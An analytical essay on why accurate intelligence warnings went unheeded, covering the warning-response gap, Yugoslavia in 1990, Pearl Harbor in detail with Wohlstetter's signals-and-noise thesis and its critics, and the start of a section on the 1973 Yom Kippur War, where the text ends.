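# Why accurate intelligence warnings failed to produce action, from Pearl Harbor to 9/11

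## What a warning is and where it can fail

An intelligence warning tells people in authority about a coming danger early enough for them to act. Governments spend heavily on these warnings, but they have many times received a correct one and done little in response. The cases scholars study most are military and terrorist surprises: Pearl Harbor in 1941, Korea in 1950, the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and the attacks of September 11, 2001. The breakup of Yugoslavia is less famous but easier to follow. On October 18, 1990, the American intelligence agencies issued a joint assessment, known as a National Intelligence Estimate, predicting that the Yugoslav federal state would stop functioning within a year and probably dissolve within two, and that the violence would be "intractable and bitter". By January 1992 Yugoslavia no longer existed. The estimate had "almost no impact on US policy", according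 to a later study quoted in the State Department's *The Breakup of Yugoslavia, 1990–1992*.

*Unheeded Warning of War* (Treverton and Miles, 2015) points out that the estimate's drafters wrongly expected the fighting to center on Kosovo and said too little about Bosnia. But the estimate's main judgment was right, and no agency dissented from it. Washington still insisted that Yugoslavia should stay together, and Secretary of State James Baker made that case in Belgrade in June 1991, the month Slovenia and Croatia declared independence.

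Researchers use the term "warning-response gap" for the failure of those who receive a warning to act on it in time. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) traces the term to research on conflict prevention rather than surprise attack, specifically to *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*, a report by George and Holl (1997) for the Carnegie Commission on Preventing Deadly Conflict. The report dealt with slowly developing crises, like the one in Yugoslavia, in which outsiders might still prevent a war. Governments watching such a crisis from abroad mostly have to decide whether to get involved. In a surprise attack, however, the government is itself the target, and the attacker is working hard to keep it from understanding what it sees.

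### From an event to a decision

The American strategist Thomas Mahnken describes warning as a chain of four steps, which Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, sets out:

1. **Collection.** An adversary does something, and the state's intelligence services observe it or miss it.
2. **Interpretation.** Analysts read the information correctly or misread it.
3. **Presentation.** The analysts' reading goes to decision-makers, who choose whether to act.
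4. **Action.** The decision-makers take the right action, the wrong one or none at all.

Different people do each of these jobs. In the United States, the National Security Agency intercepts communications and the CIA runs agents abroad. Analysts at the CIA, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the State Department's intelligence bureau interpret the material. For a National Intelligence Estimate, a senior officer of the National Intelligence Council commissions the paper, a drafter writes it, and representatives of the agencies argue over it line by line. The president, cabinet members and military commanders are responsible for acting. Britain's system is more centralized, and a staff in the Cabinet Office issues warnings. The European Union has analysts but no collectors, so it depends on what its member states choose to share.

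The Yugoslavia warning nearly failed at the second step. The first draft concluded that the Yugoslavs would "muddle through". Marten van Heuven, the council's officer for Europe, had just been to Belgrade and did not believe it, so he gave the job to another drafter.

A CIA study cited in *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) describes a "fragile chain", because a break at any one link can lose the warning. If each of the four steps succeeded nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would succeed only about two times in three. From 1978 to 2011, the United States had one official whose whole job was to watch over this chain, the National Intelligence Officer for Warning. The post was replaced by a doctrine that every analyst is a warning analyst. The intelligence scholars John Gentry and Joseph Gordon criticize this doctrine because they regard warning as a separate discipline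 that daily reporting tends to crowd out.

Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School, who edited the sixteen case studies in *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases* (2024), distinguish two types of warning failure. Proctor (2025) explains their terms in a review with the same title. In a Type A failure, the intelligence service does not detect the danger or does not report it. In a Type B failure, such as Yugoslavia, the service delivers its warning but those with authority do not act on it.

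Failures of presentation are hard to classify as Type A or Type B. In 2015 Dutch intelligence told the National Security Agency that hackers linked to Russian intelligence were inside the computers of the Democratic National Committee, the governing body of the Democratic Party. The agency told the FBI, and an FBI agent rang the committee's switchboard, where the operator put him through to a general help desk. An employee who took a later call doubted that he was from the FBI. The committee did not cooperate fully until June 2016, and in July WikiLeaks published some 20,000 of its emails. This does not look like Type A, because Dutch intelligence had found the danger and the FBI had reported it. But it is hard to call it Type B either, because for months the report reached nobody able to act. Proctor notes that several cases in the book are open to the same kind of argument.

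### Strategic and tactical warning

Warnings also differ in how specific they are. Strategic warning is notice that a kind of danger exists or is growing, without a time, place or method. Tactical warning is notice of a particular event, with enough detail about its time, place or method to guide action. Governments received both before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. American and British services warned of an attack three months ahead, and according to Copple, the field hospitals Russia set up near the border in the last days provided the tactical warning.

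Strategic and tactical warnings call for different responses. Jack Davis's *Strategic Warning* (2003), a paper for the CIA's school for analysts, compares the recipient of strategic warning to a homeowner who cannot know when a burglar will come but can still buy lights, locks and an alarm. These cost money whether or not a burglar appears, which is why strategic warning is hard to fund even when it is readily accepted. The political scientist Erik Dahl argues that detailed tactical warning is what stops attacks. Grønning and Stenslie, in an article for KCSI, an intelligence studies center at King's College London, maintain that governments can act on strategic warning if they choose broader measures. They cite Norway, where parliament gave the government power to intervene in company sales after general warnings that Russia wanted to acquire sensitive technology by buying companies. In March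 2021 the government used that power to block the sale of Bergen Engines, an engine maker. The example supports a somewhat narrower claim than theirs, because strategic warning led to the law, but the government needed a tactical warning about a particular sale before it could use it.

Writers on intelligence do not use "strategic warning" and "tactical warning" consistently. Cynthia Grabo, who wrote the classic American handbook on warning during the Cold War, used "strategic warning" only for a judgment that an enemy had probably decided to use force, and left tactical warning to military commanders. Others classify warnings by how many months or hours remain before an attack. Proctor finds the usage so confused that he would drop both terms. They are still useful, but only for asking what a recipient could reasonably have done with the information.

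An accurate warning can still come too late, because defenders need time to mobilize. In a 1991 book on the Tet Offensive, the communist attack across South Vietnam in 1968, James Wirtz wrote of the "diminishing returns" of warning. Suppose a full response takes two days. A warning that reaches the right commander three days ahead allows a full response, one that arrives a day ahead allows only part of it, and one that arrives with the attackers is almost worthless. Every hour a message spends passing between offices leaves defenders an hour less to prepare.

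The evidence for an attack usually improves as the time to respond runs out. Davis (2002) describes the resulting dilemma for analysts, who warn too late if they wait for proof but have too little of it to be believed if they warn early. A CIA text on strategic warning favors warning early. It argues that analysts can often judge an attack probable well before it happens, and that they should not make this judgment depend on a last-minute breakthrough in collection.

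### Grading a warning

Because a warning can fail in so many places, a verdict of "warning failure" is of little use to a reformer. Ikani proposes grading each warning separately on three dimensions, each with five grades. The analytical dimension covers how accurately and how soon analysts understood the threat. The process dimension covers whether the warning reached the right people. The political dimension covers receptivity, the readiness of decision-makers to hear a warning and weigh it on its merits.

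| Grade | Analytical | Process | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full success | Accurate judgment of the threat | Clear and effective delivery | Decision-makers accept the warning, consider action and have time for it |
| Near success | Minor inaccuracies | Minor delays, with time left to act | Some doubt about the right course, but good options remain |
| Moderate success/failure | Incomplete or partly misread | Delay or confusion narrows the response | Bias or low receptivity limits the options, but some action follows |
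| Significant failure | Incomplete, inaccurate or vague | Too late for the full range of options | Little action, owing to bias, rival interests or unclear responsibility |
| Complete failure | No meaningful warning in time | No delivery in time to act | No understanding, no options or no agreement, so a late response or none |

Ikani objects to calling a warning simply a success or a failure, partly because people apply the label afterwards, usually without stating their standard, and tend to judge by the outcome. Ikani counts the American warning about Ukraine as a success, even though Russia still invaded, because intelligence described the coming invasion in detail and the White House believed it. A warning can also look like a false alarm because it prompted an effective defense and the attack never came.

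The other objection is practical. A single verdict can lead reformers to fix the wrong stage of a warning, such as the analysis in two cases where better analysis would not have helped. Ikani grades the warning about the Democratic National Committee as a full success in analysis, a significant failure in process and a middling case politically. On the same grading, the European Union's warnings before Russia seized Crimea in 2014 were moderate in analysis and nearly a success in delivery, since the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers put the danger directly to their colleagues. The failure there was political, because other governments dismissed the two ministers as hawks on Russia.

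The grades are still matters of judgment, and the political column groups leaders who cannot understand a warning with leaders who understand it but have no workable response. Yet Ikani also says that decision-makers can dismiss a warning and still pass the political test if they dismiss it on substance. This makes Yugoslavia hard to grade, because some of the officials who did nothing said they could see nothing useful to do.

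### Inform or persuade

If leaders hear a warning and do not act, the warner may not have done the job. Henry Kissinger, who ran American foreign policy for much of the 1970s, reportedly complained, "You warned me, but you did not convince me." Most writers on warning side with him, according to Proctor's survey of the literature. Grabo thought a warning useless unless it led to action, and Christoph Meyer and colleagues have built a theory of warning as persuasion. The case for this view starts with the pressures on leaders. They are busy, precautions take money and political capital now, and a carefully neutral paragraph in a long report will lose their attention to problems that are already urgent.

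Grønning and Stenslie, writing for KCSI, set a lower standard. They say a warning needs some response from decision-makers, but a conscious and informed decision to do nothing is enough. Davis likewise leaves the decision and its results with the policymaker. One reason is that Western intelligence services are not supposed to recommend policy, and an analyst who sets out to persuade a minister to act against a threat is already close to recommending one. Another is that persuasion works equally well for warnings that are wrong. American agencies warned of Iraqi weapons of mass destruction that did not exist, and the invasion of 2003 followed. Ikani adds that analysts who want to be heard may simplify their findings.

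American analysts name the two positions after two CIA veterans, Robert Gates and Sherman Kent. Gates wanted analysts close to policymakers so that their work would be relevant, while Kent wanted them at a distance so that policy would not bias their work. Officials who received the Yugoslavia estimate mostly wished it had followed Gates's approach more closely. James Dobbins, then acting head of the State Department's European bureau, told Treverton and Miles that the estimate should have identified points where the United States could apply pressure. Van Heuven disagreed, saying that adding policy options would probably have lost him the agencies' unanimous agreement and that judging policy was not the estimate's function.

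Another policymaker claimed that the estimate confirmed what this official already knew, but lacked "some course of action the consequences of which would not be horrible". If that is accurate, a plainer or more forceful statement would not have helped. But Treverton and Miles are wary of such memories, because by late 1991 events had made the estimate look obvious. Van Heuven recalled that senior officials had called it overblown when it appeared and treated it with disdain.

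## Pearl Harbor, 1941, and Wohlstetter's signals and noise

The warning about Yugoslavia was a single document that senior officials could read for themselves. In 1941 the American government had no such document about Japan, only many pieces of information spread among offices in Washington and two headquarters in Hawaii, and nobody had seen all of them. On Sunday, December 7, aircraft from six Japanese carriers attacked the United States Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, its base on the Hawaiian island of Oahu. The attack killed about 2,400 Americans and brought the United States into the Second World War.

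American commanders had long known that an air attack on Pearl Harbor was possible. Copple notes that war games at the Naval War College opened with Japanese carriers raiding the base. In January 1941 the secretary of the navy ranked air bombing first among the dangers to it. In March the Army and Navy air commanders in Hawaii, General Martin and Admiral Bellinger, wrote that a fast raiding force might arrive with no warning from intelligence. Hawaii therefore had plenty of strategic warning, but it is much harder to say how much tactical warning it had.

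A joint committee of Congress investigated the attack in 1945 and 1946, and the Central Intelligence Group's *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946) summarized the committee's findings for the head of the group, which soon became the CIA. The committee placed direct responsibility on the two commanders in Hawaii, Admiral Husband Kimmel of the Pacific Fleet and General Walter Short, whose Army forces were assigned to protect the fleet in harbor. But it also faulted the intelligence and war plans staffs in Washington, who had information that Kimmel and Short never received.

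### What Washington could read

The best of that information was MAGIC, the cover name for decoded Japanese diplomatic messages. In September 1940 Army codebreakers worked out PURPLE, their name for the cipher machine that Tokyo used for its most secret messages to its embassies. David Kahn, a historian of codebreaking, writes in a 1991 article on HistoryNet that they solved most PURPLE messages within hours. Messages to consulates, such as the one in Honolulu, usually went in lesser codes, and those took an average of a week from interception to delivery. By December 1941 the Americans could understand only 10 to 15 percent of each message in the Japanese navy's main code, so they followed Japan's diplomacy closely but its fleet hardly at all.

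Codebreakers solved and translated 50 to 75 messages a day. Intelligence officers picked out the most important, carried them in locked briefcases to the president and a handful of cabinet members and service chiefs, waited while they read, then took the papers back and burned them. These precautions were meant to keep Japan from learning that its codes were broken. Neither Kimmel nor Short was on the list. The Army did not trust its own codes enough to send the material to Hawaii, and its intelligence chief, General Sherman Miles, had the impression that the Navy would pass anything relevant to Short. The Navy did send some of it to Kimmel in paraphrase. Admiral Harold Stark, the chief of naval operations, and Admiral Kelly Turner, his head of war plans, both thought that Kimmel was getting the MAGIC decrypts themselves, and in more than six months neither checked.

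The messages that later looked most damning went between Tokyo and the Honolulu consulate. On September 24 Tokyo told the consulate to divide the waters of Pearl Harbor into areas and report which ships lay in each. On November 15 it asked for these reports twice a week, at irregular times, because relations with the United States were "most critical". The Navy translated the November 15 message on December 3. After the attack people called these the "bomb plot" messages, because a grid of ships at anchor would help a bomber pilot find targets.

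Officers in Washington who saw the messages thought they showed that Japanese intelligence was thorough or wanted shorter cables. This was reasonable because Japanese consulates were also reporting on ships at Manila, Panama, San Diego and Seattle. Kahn counts 59 such intercepts about the Philippines between August 1 and December 6, and 20 about Hawaii. The committee accepted that nobody could have concluded from the messages that Japan was planning to bomb the harbor, but it thought such interest in the fleet's base should have prompted Washington to send them to Hawaii, which Washington did not do. Oddly, when Japanese officers listed after the war what the attacking force had used, they left out the harbor grid.

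### The war warning and the sabotage alert

Washington warned Hawaii that war was close. On November 27, with negotiations over, Stark sent Kimmel a dispatch that began "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning." He expected Japan to move within days. He named the likely targets as the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula north of Malaya, or possibly Borneo, but did not mention Hawaii.

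Short received a separate message the same day in the name of General George Marshall, the Army chief of staff. Its text appears in ibiblio's *Critical Period*, an online copy of part of the report from the Army Pearl Harbor Board's 1944 inquiry. The message warned Short that hostile action was "possible at any moment" and directed him to undertake reconnaissance and whatever other measures he thought necessary. It hedged this order by also telling him to let Japan commit the first overt act, avoid alarming civilians, tell as few officers as possible and report what he had done.

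Short's standing procedure had three alert levels. No. 1 guarded against sabotage, and Nos. 2 and 3 prepared for attack from outside. Within an hour he ordered No. 1. The first official inquiry, the Roberts Commission, found that this left Army aircraft needing four hours' notice to fly, as reported in Time's *How Pearl Harbor Happened*. The planes stood wing to wing on their airfields, which helped sentries guard them but also made them easier to bomb. Short then cabled Washington: "Report Department alerted to prevent sabotage. Liaison with Navy."

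He later explained to the board that he had concluded the War Department expected nothing worse than sabotage, and that a higher alert would have interrupted the training his airmen needed to ferry planes to the Philippines. He also took the passage about civilians as a caution against any incident with Hawaii's large Japanese population. A cable from Army intelligence that described sabotage as probable arrived later the same day, so at most it confirmed a choice he had already made. When Washington did not object to his report, he became "a hundred percent convinced" that it agreed.

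Nobody in Washington had agreed to the measures in Short's reply. The secretary of war, Henry Stimson, wrote "Noted" on it, and the Army's chief of war plans initialed it. Marshall's office stamped it, but Marshall did not add his usual initials and could not remember seeing it. It had come in behind a reply from General Douglas MacArthur in the Philippines, which Marshall did initial. MacArthur and the commanders in Panama and on the West Coast had received similar messages, and all three reported stronger measures than Short's. Their replies are evidence against the idea that the wording alone misled Short. But officials in Washington had asked for a report, and they missed the chance it gave them to catch this kind of mistake.

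The Army and the Navy in Hawaii also misjudged each other. Short assumed that the Navy was flying long-range reconnaissance, and Kimmel assumed that the Army had its radar, antiaircraft guns and fighters ready, but neither asked the other. Kimmel had not even made sure that Bellinger, who was responsible for the Navy's patrol planes, knew about the war warning. The Japanese force, approaching from the north, tracked those planes by their radio signals and found that all of them were searching southwest of Oahu.

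### The last week

Between December 3 and 6, Kimmel learned four times that Japanese diplomats were destroying their codes and secret papers, at posts including Washington, London, Hong Kong, Singapore and Manila. Almost every Army and Navy expert who testified said that this meant war, and most witnesses called it the most significant news of the period. But it did not show where the war would start, and a planned attack on British territory would have explained much of the destruction. Kimmel testified that he had not thought the news vitally important or taken it to mean immediate war with the United States, and he did not pass it to Short.

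The committee called that omission "inexcusable". Short told the committee that this news would have affected him more than anything else and that he would have ordered a more serious alert. There is some reason to doubt him. An officer on his intelligence staff heard about the code burning from Navy sources around December 3, and the FBI told the same officer that the Honolulu consulate was burning papers too. Some evidence indicates that this information reached Short, although two senators called the point unproven in a minority report.

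The Navy had also lost track of Japan's aircraft carriers. On December 1 the Japanese fleet changed its radio call signs only a month after the previous change, instead of the usual six. The next day Kimmel's intelligence officer, Edwin Layton, told him that there was no reliable information about four of the carriers. Layton assumed that they were in home waters, and Kimmel accepted this. The assumption was reasonable, because carriers had disappeared from radio traffic in February and again in July, and both times analysts had guessed correctly that they were near Japan. Japan also tried to encourage the error by keeping the striking force silent while stations on land sent false radio traffic. The U.S. Naval Institute's *How Japanese Did It* (2009) treats such deception as one of four preparations that let the fleet approach unseen.

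### The morning of December 7

On the evening of December 6, codebreakers in Washington had the first thirteen parts of a fourteen-part note from Tokyo, Japan's final answer in the negotiations. Junior officers did not get them to Marshall or Stark that night. The next morning, the codebreakers read an instruction to the Japanese ambassador to deliver the note at exactly 1 p.m. Washington time. That was 7:30 a.m. in Hawaii, but the hour alone did not single out Hawaii from other places in the Pacific. The committee thought the message should have suggested that Japan would act somewhere at that hour.

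Stark hesitated to send another warning because he believed the outposts were already alert and he did not want to confuse them. Marshall wrote one as soon as he saw the message. The Army's radio could not get through to Hawaii that morning, and the officer in charge of sending Marshall's warning did not tell him. The warning went by commercial telegraph and reached Short's headquarters after the attack had begun.

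Forces in Hawaii had two last indications of their own. Between 6:33 and 6:45 a.m., the destroyer *Ward* and a Navy patrol plane sank a small submarine off the harbor entrance, and the *Ward's* report reached the naval base's watch officer at 7:12. Meanwhile, two Army privates at the Opana radar station, on Oahu's northern tip, detected a large group of aircraft more than 130 miles away. They first picked up the aircraft at about 7:02, according to the National WWII Museum's *Kermit Tyler*, and telephoned the Army's information center at about 7:15.

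Kermit Tyler, an Army pilot, took the call. The Roberts Commission's *Testimony of Lieutenant Kermit A. Tyler, Air Corps, United States Army* confirms his service, though Copple describes him as a Navy lieutenant. He had seen the plotting board at work only once before. The plotters had gone to breakfast at seven, and no controller was on duty. Asked whether he had any real idea of his duties, he answered, "I had very little, sir." On his way to work he had heard a radio station playing in the small hours, which made him suspect that American B-17 bombers were on their way in. A flight of B-17s was in fact due from the mainland that morning. He told the caller not to worry about it, and the first bombs fell at 7:55.

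Even a perfect response to the radar report would have come late. Forty minutes was enough time to man guns and to get some fighters into the air if they had been ready, but Short's alert gave the Army's aircraft four hours to get ready to fly. In the terms Wirtz later used for Tet, the warning had lost most of its value before Tyler picked up the telephone.

### Wohlstetter's explanation

For twenty years Americans argued about whom to blame. Some accused the commanders in Hawaii, and others accused President Franklin Roosevelt of letting the attack happen to get into the war. Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) offered an explanation that changed the argument. She was a historian at the RAND Corporation, a research organization that did much of its work for the Air Force, and she drew mainly on the 39 volumes of the congressional hearings. The Pentagon at first classified the manuscript,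 so for a time she was not allowed to read her own research, according to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019).

Wohlstetter wrote, "Never before have we had so complete an intelligence picture of the ..." but she added that no person or agency ever held all the signals at once. None of the last estimates of Japan's targets included Pearl Harbor, and nobody knew the date or hour of the attack. American officers also underestimated what the Japanese navy could do and the risks it would accept.

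Wohlstetter uses "signal" for evidence that points to a particular danger and "noise" for the irrelevant or misleading material around it. In a later RAND paper, excerpted at length by the business blog SKMurphy (2018), she compared people who look back at a surprise to readers who start a detective story at the last page. They find the clues easily and forget the noise first. Before December 7, every signal had at least one other sensible reading. An officer who took the harbor reports for routine spying, or assumed the silent carriers were in port, was following the evidence as well as a colleague who feared the worst, and perhaps better.

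Officers chose among the possible readings of the evidence largely by what they already expected. They expected Japan to go south, toward Malaya and the Dutch East Indies, or perhaps north against the Soviet Union. Good evidence supported both expectations, and Japan did attack southward on the same day as Pearl Harbor. Each report of troopships in the South China Sea strengthened this correct belief and made it harder to ask what else Japan might be doing. Reports from the two-year-old war in Europe also took up the officers' time.

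Wohlstetter describes three earlier alerts in Hawaii in 1941, on June 17, July 25 and October 16. In the October message, the Navy called the fall of the Japanese cabinet "a grave situation" and ordered precautions. Two days later, the War Department told Short that it expected no abrupt change in Japanese policy. On November 24, Stark warned of a possible surprise move "in any direction", and the war warning followed three days later. By then, a commander in Hawaii had already received warnings that no attack followed, and had seen the Army and Navy in Washington disagree about how serious the situation was.

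Secrecy made this worse. The few people allowed to see MAGIC read each message briefly and gave it back, so none of them could compare a month's messages and look for a pattern. Each also assumed that the others were drawing the same conclusions. The general in charge of the Army's intelligence branch never saw the material, although one of his subordinates delivered it to other people.

People also used the word "alert" without checking that they meant the same thing by it. Short used it for three different conditions, and he had ordered the lowest. A hurried reader in Washington could see "alerted" and "Liaison with Navy" and conclude that Hawaii was ready. Stark thought his outposts were on the alert when he hesitated over the one o'clock message, and in Hawaii each service believed the other was on alert.

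Wohlstetter did not think better intelligence would cure this. An attacker can change plans up to the last minute, and Japan settled on the Pearl Harbor raid very late, so an analyst can reason well and still make a firm prediction that turns out wrong. "No magic, in code or otherwise, will provide certainty," she wrote, and plans have to work without it. In his *Book review of Pearl Harbor* for the CIA's journal, Lyman Kirkpatrick admired the book but doubted that its conclusions still fully applied. He pointed out that the United States had no organization for systematic analysis or joint estimates in 1941 but had since built one.

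In the book's foreword, the economist Thomas Schelling faulted the government's strategic analysis more than its warning. He wrote that a government had rarely been more expectant, but that it expected the wrong thing. He blamed a "poverty of expectations", meaning a habit of planning for a few familiar dangers and treating unfamiliar ones as improbable. The fleet had moved to Hawaii to deter Japan, and planners forgot that it could also be a very good target.

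Schelling also thought of surprise as something that happens to an organization more than to the people in it. It includes, he wrote, "responsibility so poorly defined or so ambiguously delegated that action gets lost", as well as intelligence too sensitive to give to those who need it and dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling. Nearly all of this appears in the hearings. Miles relied on the Navy to inform Short, Kimmel and Short relied on each other, and Tyler was alone in a room with no instructions.

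Events after the bombing began help distinguish these failures of responsibility from noise. By eight o'clock nobody in Hawaii doubted that Japan was attacking. Army radar tracked the raiders as they flew back north to their carriers. The Navy needed this information to go after them, but Kimmel testified that he did not get it for two days. On the day of the attack, the Army also took from a Japanese plane a chart showing the carriers' position, but did not show it to the Navy until the afternoon. These delays happened because the two services had never arranged to share such information, not because the evidence was ambiguous.

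### Whether there were any signals

Kahn rejects the premise of Wohlstetter's account. He argues that there was no signal for the noise to drown out, because Japan never sent a message naming Pearl Harbor as a target. Its ambassadors in Washington and its consuls did not know the plan, and no radio message to the ships of the striking force mentioned Pearl Harbor. For Kahn, the attack succeeded because Japan kept its secret, leaving codebreakers no message that would have revealed the target. On this account, Pearl Harbor was mostly what the Norwegian scholars Grønning and Stenslie call a Type A failure, in which intelligence never detects the danger.

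Kahn is persuasive about the intercepts. Every document that critics have produced since 1945 points to Pearl Harbor only if the reader already knows about the attack. Fred Parker, a retired communications intelligence analyst, went through Japanese messages that the Americans intercepted before the attack but decoded only afterwards. He found an order to "Climb Mount Niitaka 1208" and the position of a tanker on the striking force's route home. The number gave the date of the attack, December 8 in Japan, but nothing in the order pointed to Hawaii. The battle of Midway six months later also supports Kahn, since codebreakers did identify the target there and the Navy acted on it. The political scientist Ariel Levite later examined this contrast at length.

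But Kahn uses "signal" to mean something close to proof, while Wohlstetter meant any evidence that points toward an action. By her definition, the code burning was a signal of war, and the submarine and the radar contact were signals of an attack on Oahu itself. None of these depended on a message naming the target. Short did not need the target's name to follow his instructions either, since Marshall had ordered reconnaissance on November 27 without knowing where Japan would strike.

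The Philippines are a difficult case for Kahn's argument. The war warning listed them first among the targets, the forces there had their own PURPLE machine, and MacArthur had reported stronger precautions than Short had. Japan surprised those forces too, as Kahn mentions while answering a different argument. If commanders who had been given the right target were still unready, Hawaii's absence from the list of targets cannot fully explain the surprise there.

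Another objection to Wohlstetter is that the distinction between signals and noise depends on the agency reading the files. In *Constructing Cassandra* (2013), a study of four surprises that the CIA suffered after the war, Milo Jones and Philippe Silberzahn argue that an agency's culture, including whom it hires and what kind of information it respects, determines which facts its members treat as signals at all. Two agencies with identical files could then disagree about which facts were signals, and collecting more information would not help either one.

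On December 6 the FBI gave Army and Navy intelligence a transcript of a telephone call between a Honolulu resident named Mori and someone in Japan. The person in Japan asked about daily flights, searchlights and the ships in harbor. They also talked about flowers, and American officers suspected a code. The FBI agent was alarmed. When a junior intelligence officer took the transcript to Short that evening, Short and his intelligence chief saw nothing to get excited about and suggested that the man was perhaps "too intelligence conscious". Their reaction is hard to explain as noise, because Short had the transcript in front of him and someone there telling him why it mattered.

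The committee found the same attitude elsewhere. The Army and Navy treated intelligence as just another tour of duty, and the Navy's war planners guarded their authority so closely that the director of naval intelligence did not know what warnings they were sending to the Pacific. But culture cannot explain everything, since MacArthur and the generals in Panama and California belonged to the same Army as Short, received much the same message and reported stronger measures. Culture is also easy to blame after a failure, when anything an agency overlooked can be cited as something its culture kept it from seeing.

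### What a calculating analyst might have done

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, built a mathematical model to work out what a careful analyst could have concluded from the material available, which is one way to test these arguments. The model's analyst works in the Navy's War Plans Division in Washington, starts ten days before the attack and has to decide every twelve hours whether to issue an alert or wait for more information.

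The analyst first estimates what orders the Japanese carriers have. The model allows two degrees of urgency and six targets: Manila Bay, Singapore and the Kra Peninsula, Borneo, Thailand, the Kuril Islands, and Oahu. It then divides the Pacific into triangles 648 nautical miles on a side, about a day's steaming at 27 knots, and assigns a probability that the fleet is in each one. The fleet tends to move toward its target. A move becomes about 2.7 times less likely for each additional triangle it leaves on the shortest route to the target, a rule that spared the modelers some 776 separate guesses. A fleet with urgent orders has a 5 percent chance of staying where it is in any half-day, compared with 40 percent for a fleet without them. The fleet attacks if it comes within 300 nautical miles of its target.

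Every half-day the analyst revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which weights each possibility by how well it predicts what the analyst has just observed. From November 27, the analyst observed only that the carriers were silent. This silence was evidence because it was more likely on some routes than on others. The March study by Martin and Bellinger had already judged that a force bound for Hawaii might well arrive undetected, while carriers in Japan's central Pacific islands would normally produce a lot of radio traffic. Officers at the time mostly treated the silence as an absence of news.

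The carriers' radio silence was evidence of an attack on Hawaii only to the extent that it was more likely from a fleet heading there than from a fleet doing anything else. Suppose, with invented figures, that an analyst initially gives an attack a 5 percent chance. If ten days of silence are four times as likely from a fleet heading to Hawaii, the estimate rises to about 17 percent. If they are twice as likely, it rises to just under 10 percent. An analyst who remembered that silent carriers had turned out to be near Japan in February and July might have thought the silence about equally likely either way and stayed at 5 percent.

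The model then compares the costs of an alert now with those of waiting. Leaving out attitudes to risk and the discounting of future costs, the cost of an alert is:

cost of alert = cost of the response + (probability that the attack comes before the response is ready × loss if it does)

Blum and Paté-Cornell's main result is that even a small probability of attack can justify an alert when the possible loss is as large as a fleet. They conclude that the silence carried considerable information, which officers misread. They also conclude that this kind of reasoning might have given commanders something valuable, because the consequences of an attack were so serious even though the probability of any particular one was fairly low. They do not claim that the analyst would have predicted the raid.

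The result partly answers Kahn, since it shows that a fleet's radio silence could be useful evidence. But it depends on choices that were easier to make in hindsight. The Army study from which the modelers took their list of Japanese objectives did not mention Hawaii. They added Oahu because reports from November 1941 warned that Japan might act "unpredictably", a word that one report clearly used to mean an attack on the Pacific Fleet in Hawaii or the Philippines. An analyst who left Oahu off the list, as the last real estimates did, would have given it a probability of zero, which no amount of radio silence could have raised. The model therefore could not have corrected the poverty of expectations that Schelling described.

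The model also starts from a Navy mistake. On November 26 naval intelligence in the Philippines cabled that its best indications put all the carriers still around Sasebo and Kure, in southern Japan. Washington treated this as certain, and so does the model, although the striking force had by then gathered in the Kurils, far to the north. Later reports had a similar fault. Analysts wrote that there was "Nothing to indicate Fleet out of home waters", which may have meant only that they had no idea where the fleet was, but could easily be read to mean that it was at home.

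The model's main omission is what went wrong after the warnings were sent. It assumes that the analyst and the commander want the same things, that a plan exists for each kind of alert, and that an alert triggers the right plan. But Marshall's message of November 27 triggered a plan against saboteurs. The model also assumes that an attack will eventually come, so it treats every false alert as merely early. Kimmel and Short could not assume that after three alerts in six months.

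## The Yom Kippur War, 1973, and the cost of false alarms

Kimmel and Short commanded full-time forces, so a higher alert in Hawaii would mostly have reduced their training. To prepare for war in 1973, Israel had to call most of its soldiers away from civilian jobs. At about 2 p.m. on October 6, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, Egypt attacked Israeli positions along the Suez Canal while Syria attacked on the Golan Heights. Israel recovered and had the military advantage when the war ended after 19 days, but more than 2,600 of its soldiers died. Its intelligence services had watched both armies gather, and its leaders had spent the day before the attack discussing how to respond.

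### Forty-eight hours

About four-fifths of Israel's army were reservists, while Egypt and Syria kept most of their soldiers on active service. Chorev (1996), in *Surprise Attack*, notes that Israel also had little territory to give up while it gathered its forces and could not keep its units fully ready for long. Israel's plans therefore assumed more than 48 hours' warning to call up the reserves and get them to the front. The director of Military Intelligence, the army branch that wrote Israel's national intelligence estimates, had promised the general staff this much notice.

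Nobody outside the intelligence services knew enough to check this promise. Ehud Barak, a general who later became prime minister, wrote that even the services' own estimates of how much warning to expect are largely speculative, because the enemy controls many of the factors. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the war for the government, found no grounds for an absolute guarantee. Israel was relying on a forecast for the protection its neighbors got from standing troops.

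### The Concept

Military Intelligence believed Egypt would not attack until it had aircraft that could strike deep inside Israel and enough Scud missiles to deter Israel from striking deep inside Egypt. It also believed Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis later called this set of beliefs "the Concept", which Copple describes as an informal checklist.

The Concept came from good intelligence, and it made sense while Egypt meant to reconquer the whole Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967. But during 1972 President Anwar Sadat settled on a smaller war. Brookings' *The fog of certainty* explains that he expected the United States and the Soviet Union to step in and force negotiations if his army could hold some territory for even a few days. He did not need bombers for this, because antiaircraft missiles could protect his troops near the canal. Israel knew about the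 missiles but not about the new plan. General Eli Zeira, the head of Military Intelligence, kept watching Egyptian airfields for signs of a bombing campaign that Egypt no longer intended.

Low estimates of Egypt's capabilities also made its threats easier to dismiss. In July 1973 the defense minister, Moshe Dayan, said he expected no general war for ten years. On September 17, Zeira told the general staff that Israeli air superiority left the Arab states unable to go to war for the moment. Chorev argues that the Israelis assumed nobody would start a war without expecting to win it, but that Sadat could lose militarily and still gain politically.

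### Exercises and the alert of spring 1973

From the late 1960s, Egypt held a yearly exercise near the canal to simulate an invasion, and Israeli analysts learned to expect the troops each autumn. About a week before the war, Egypt announced it was mobilizing four divisions of reservists for the exercise. On October 4, it announced it had released 20,000 of these reservists. Copple points out that Egypt needed only enough doubt, not complete surprise, to keep Israel from calling up its reserves two days before the war.

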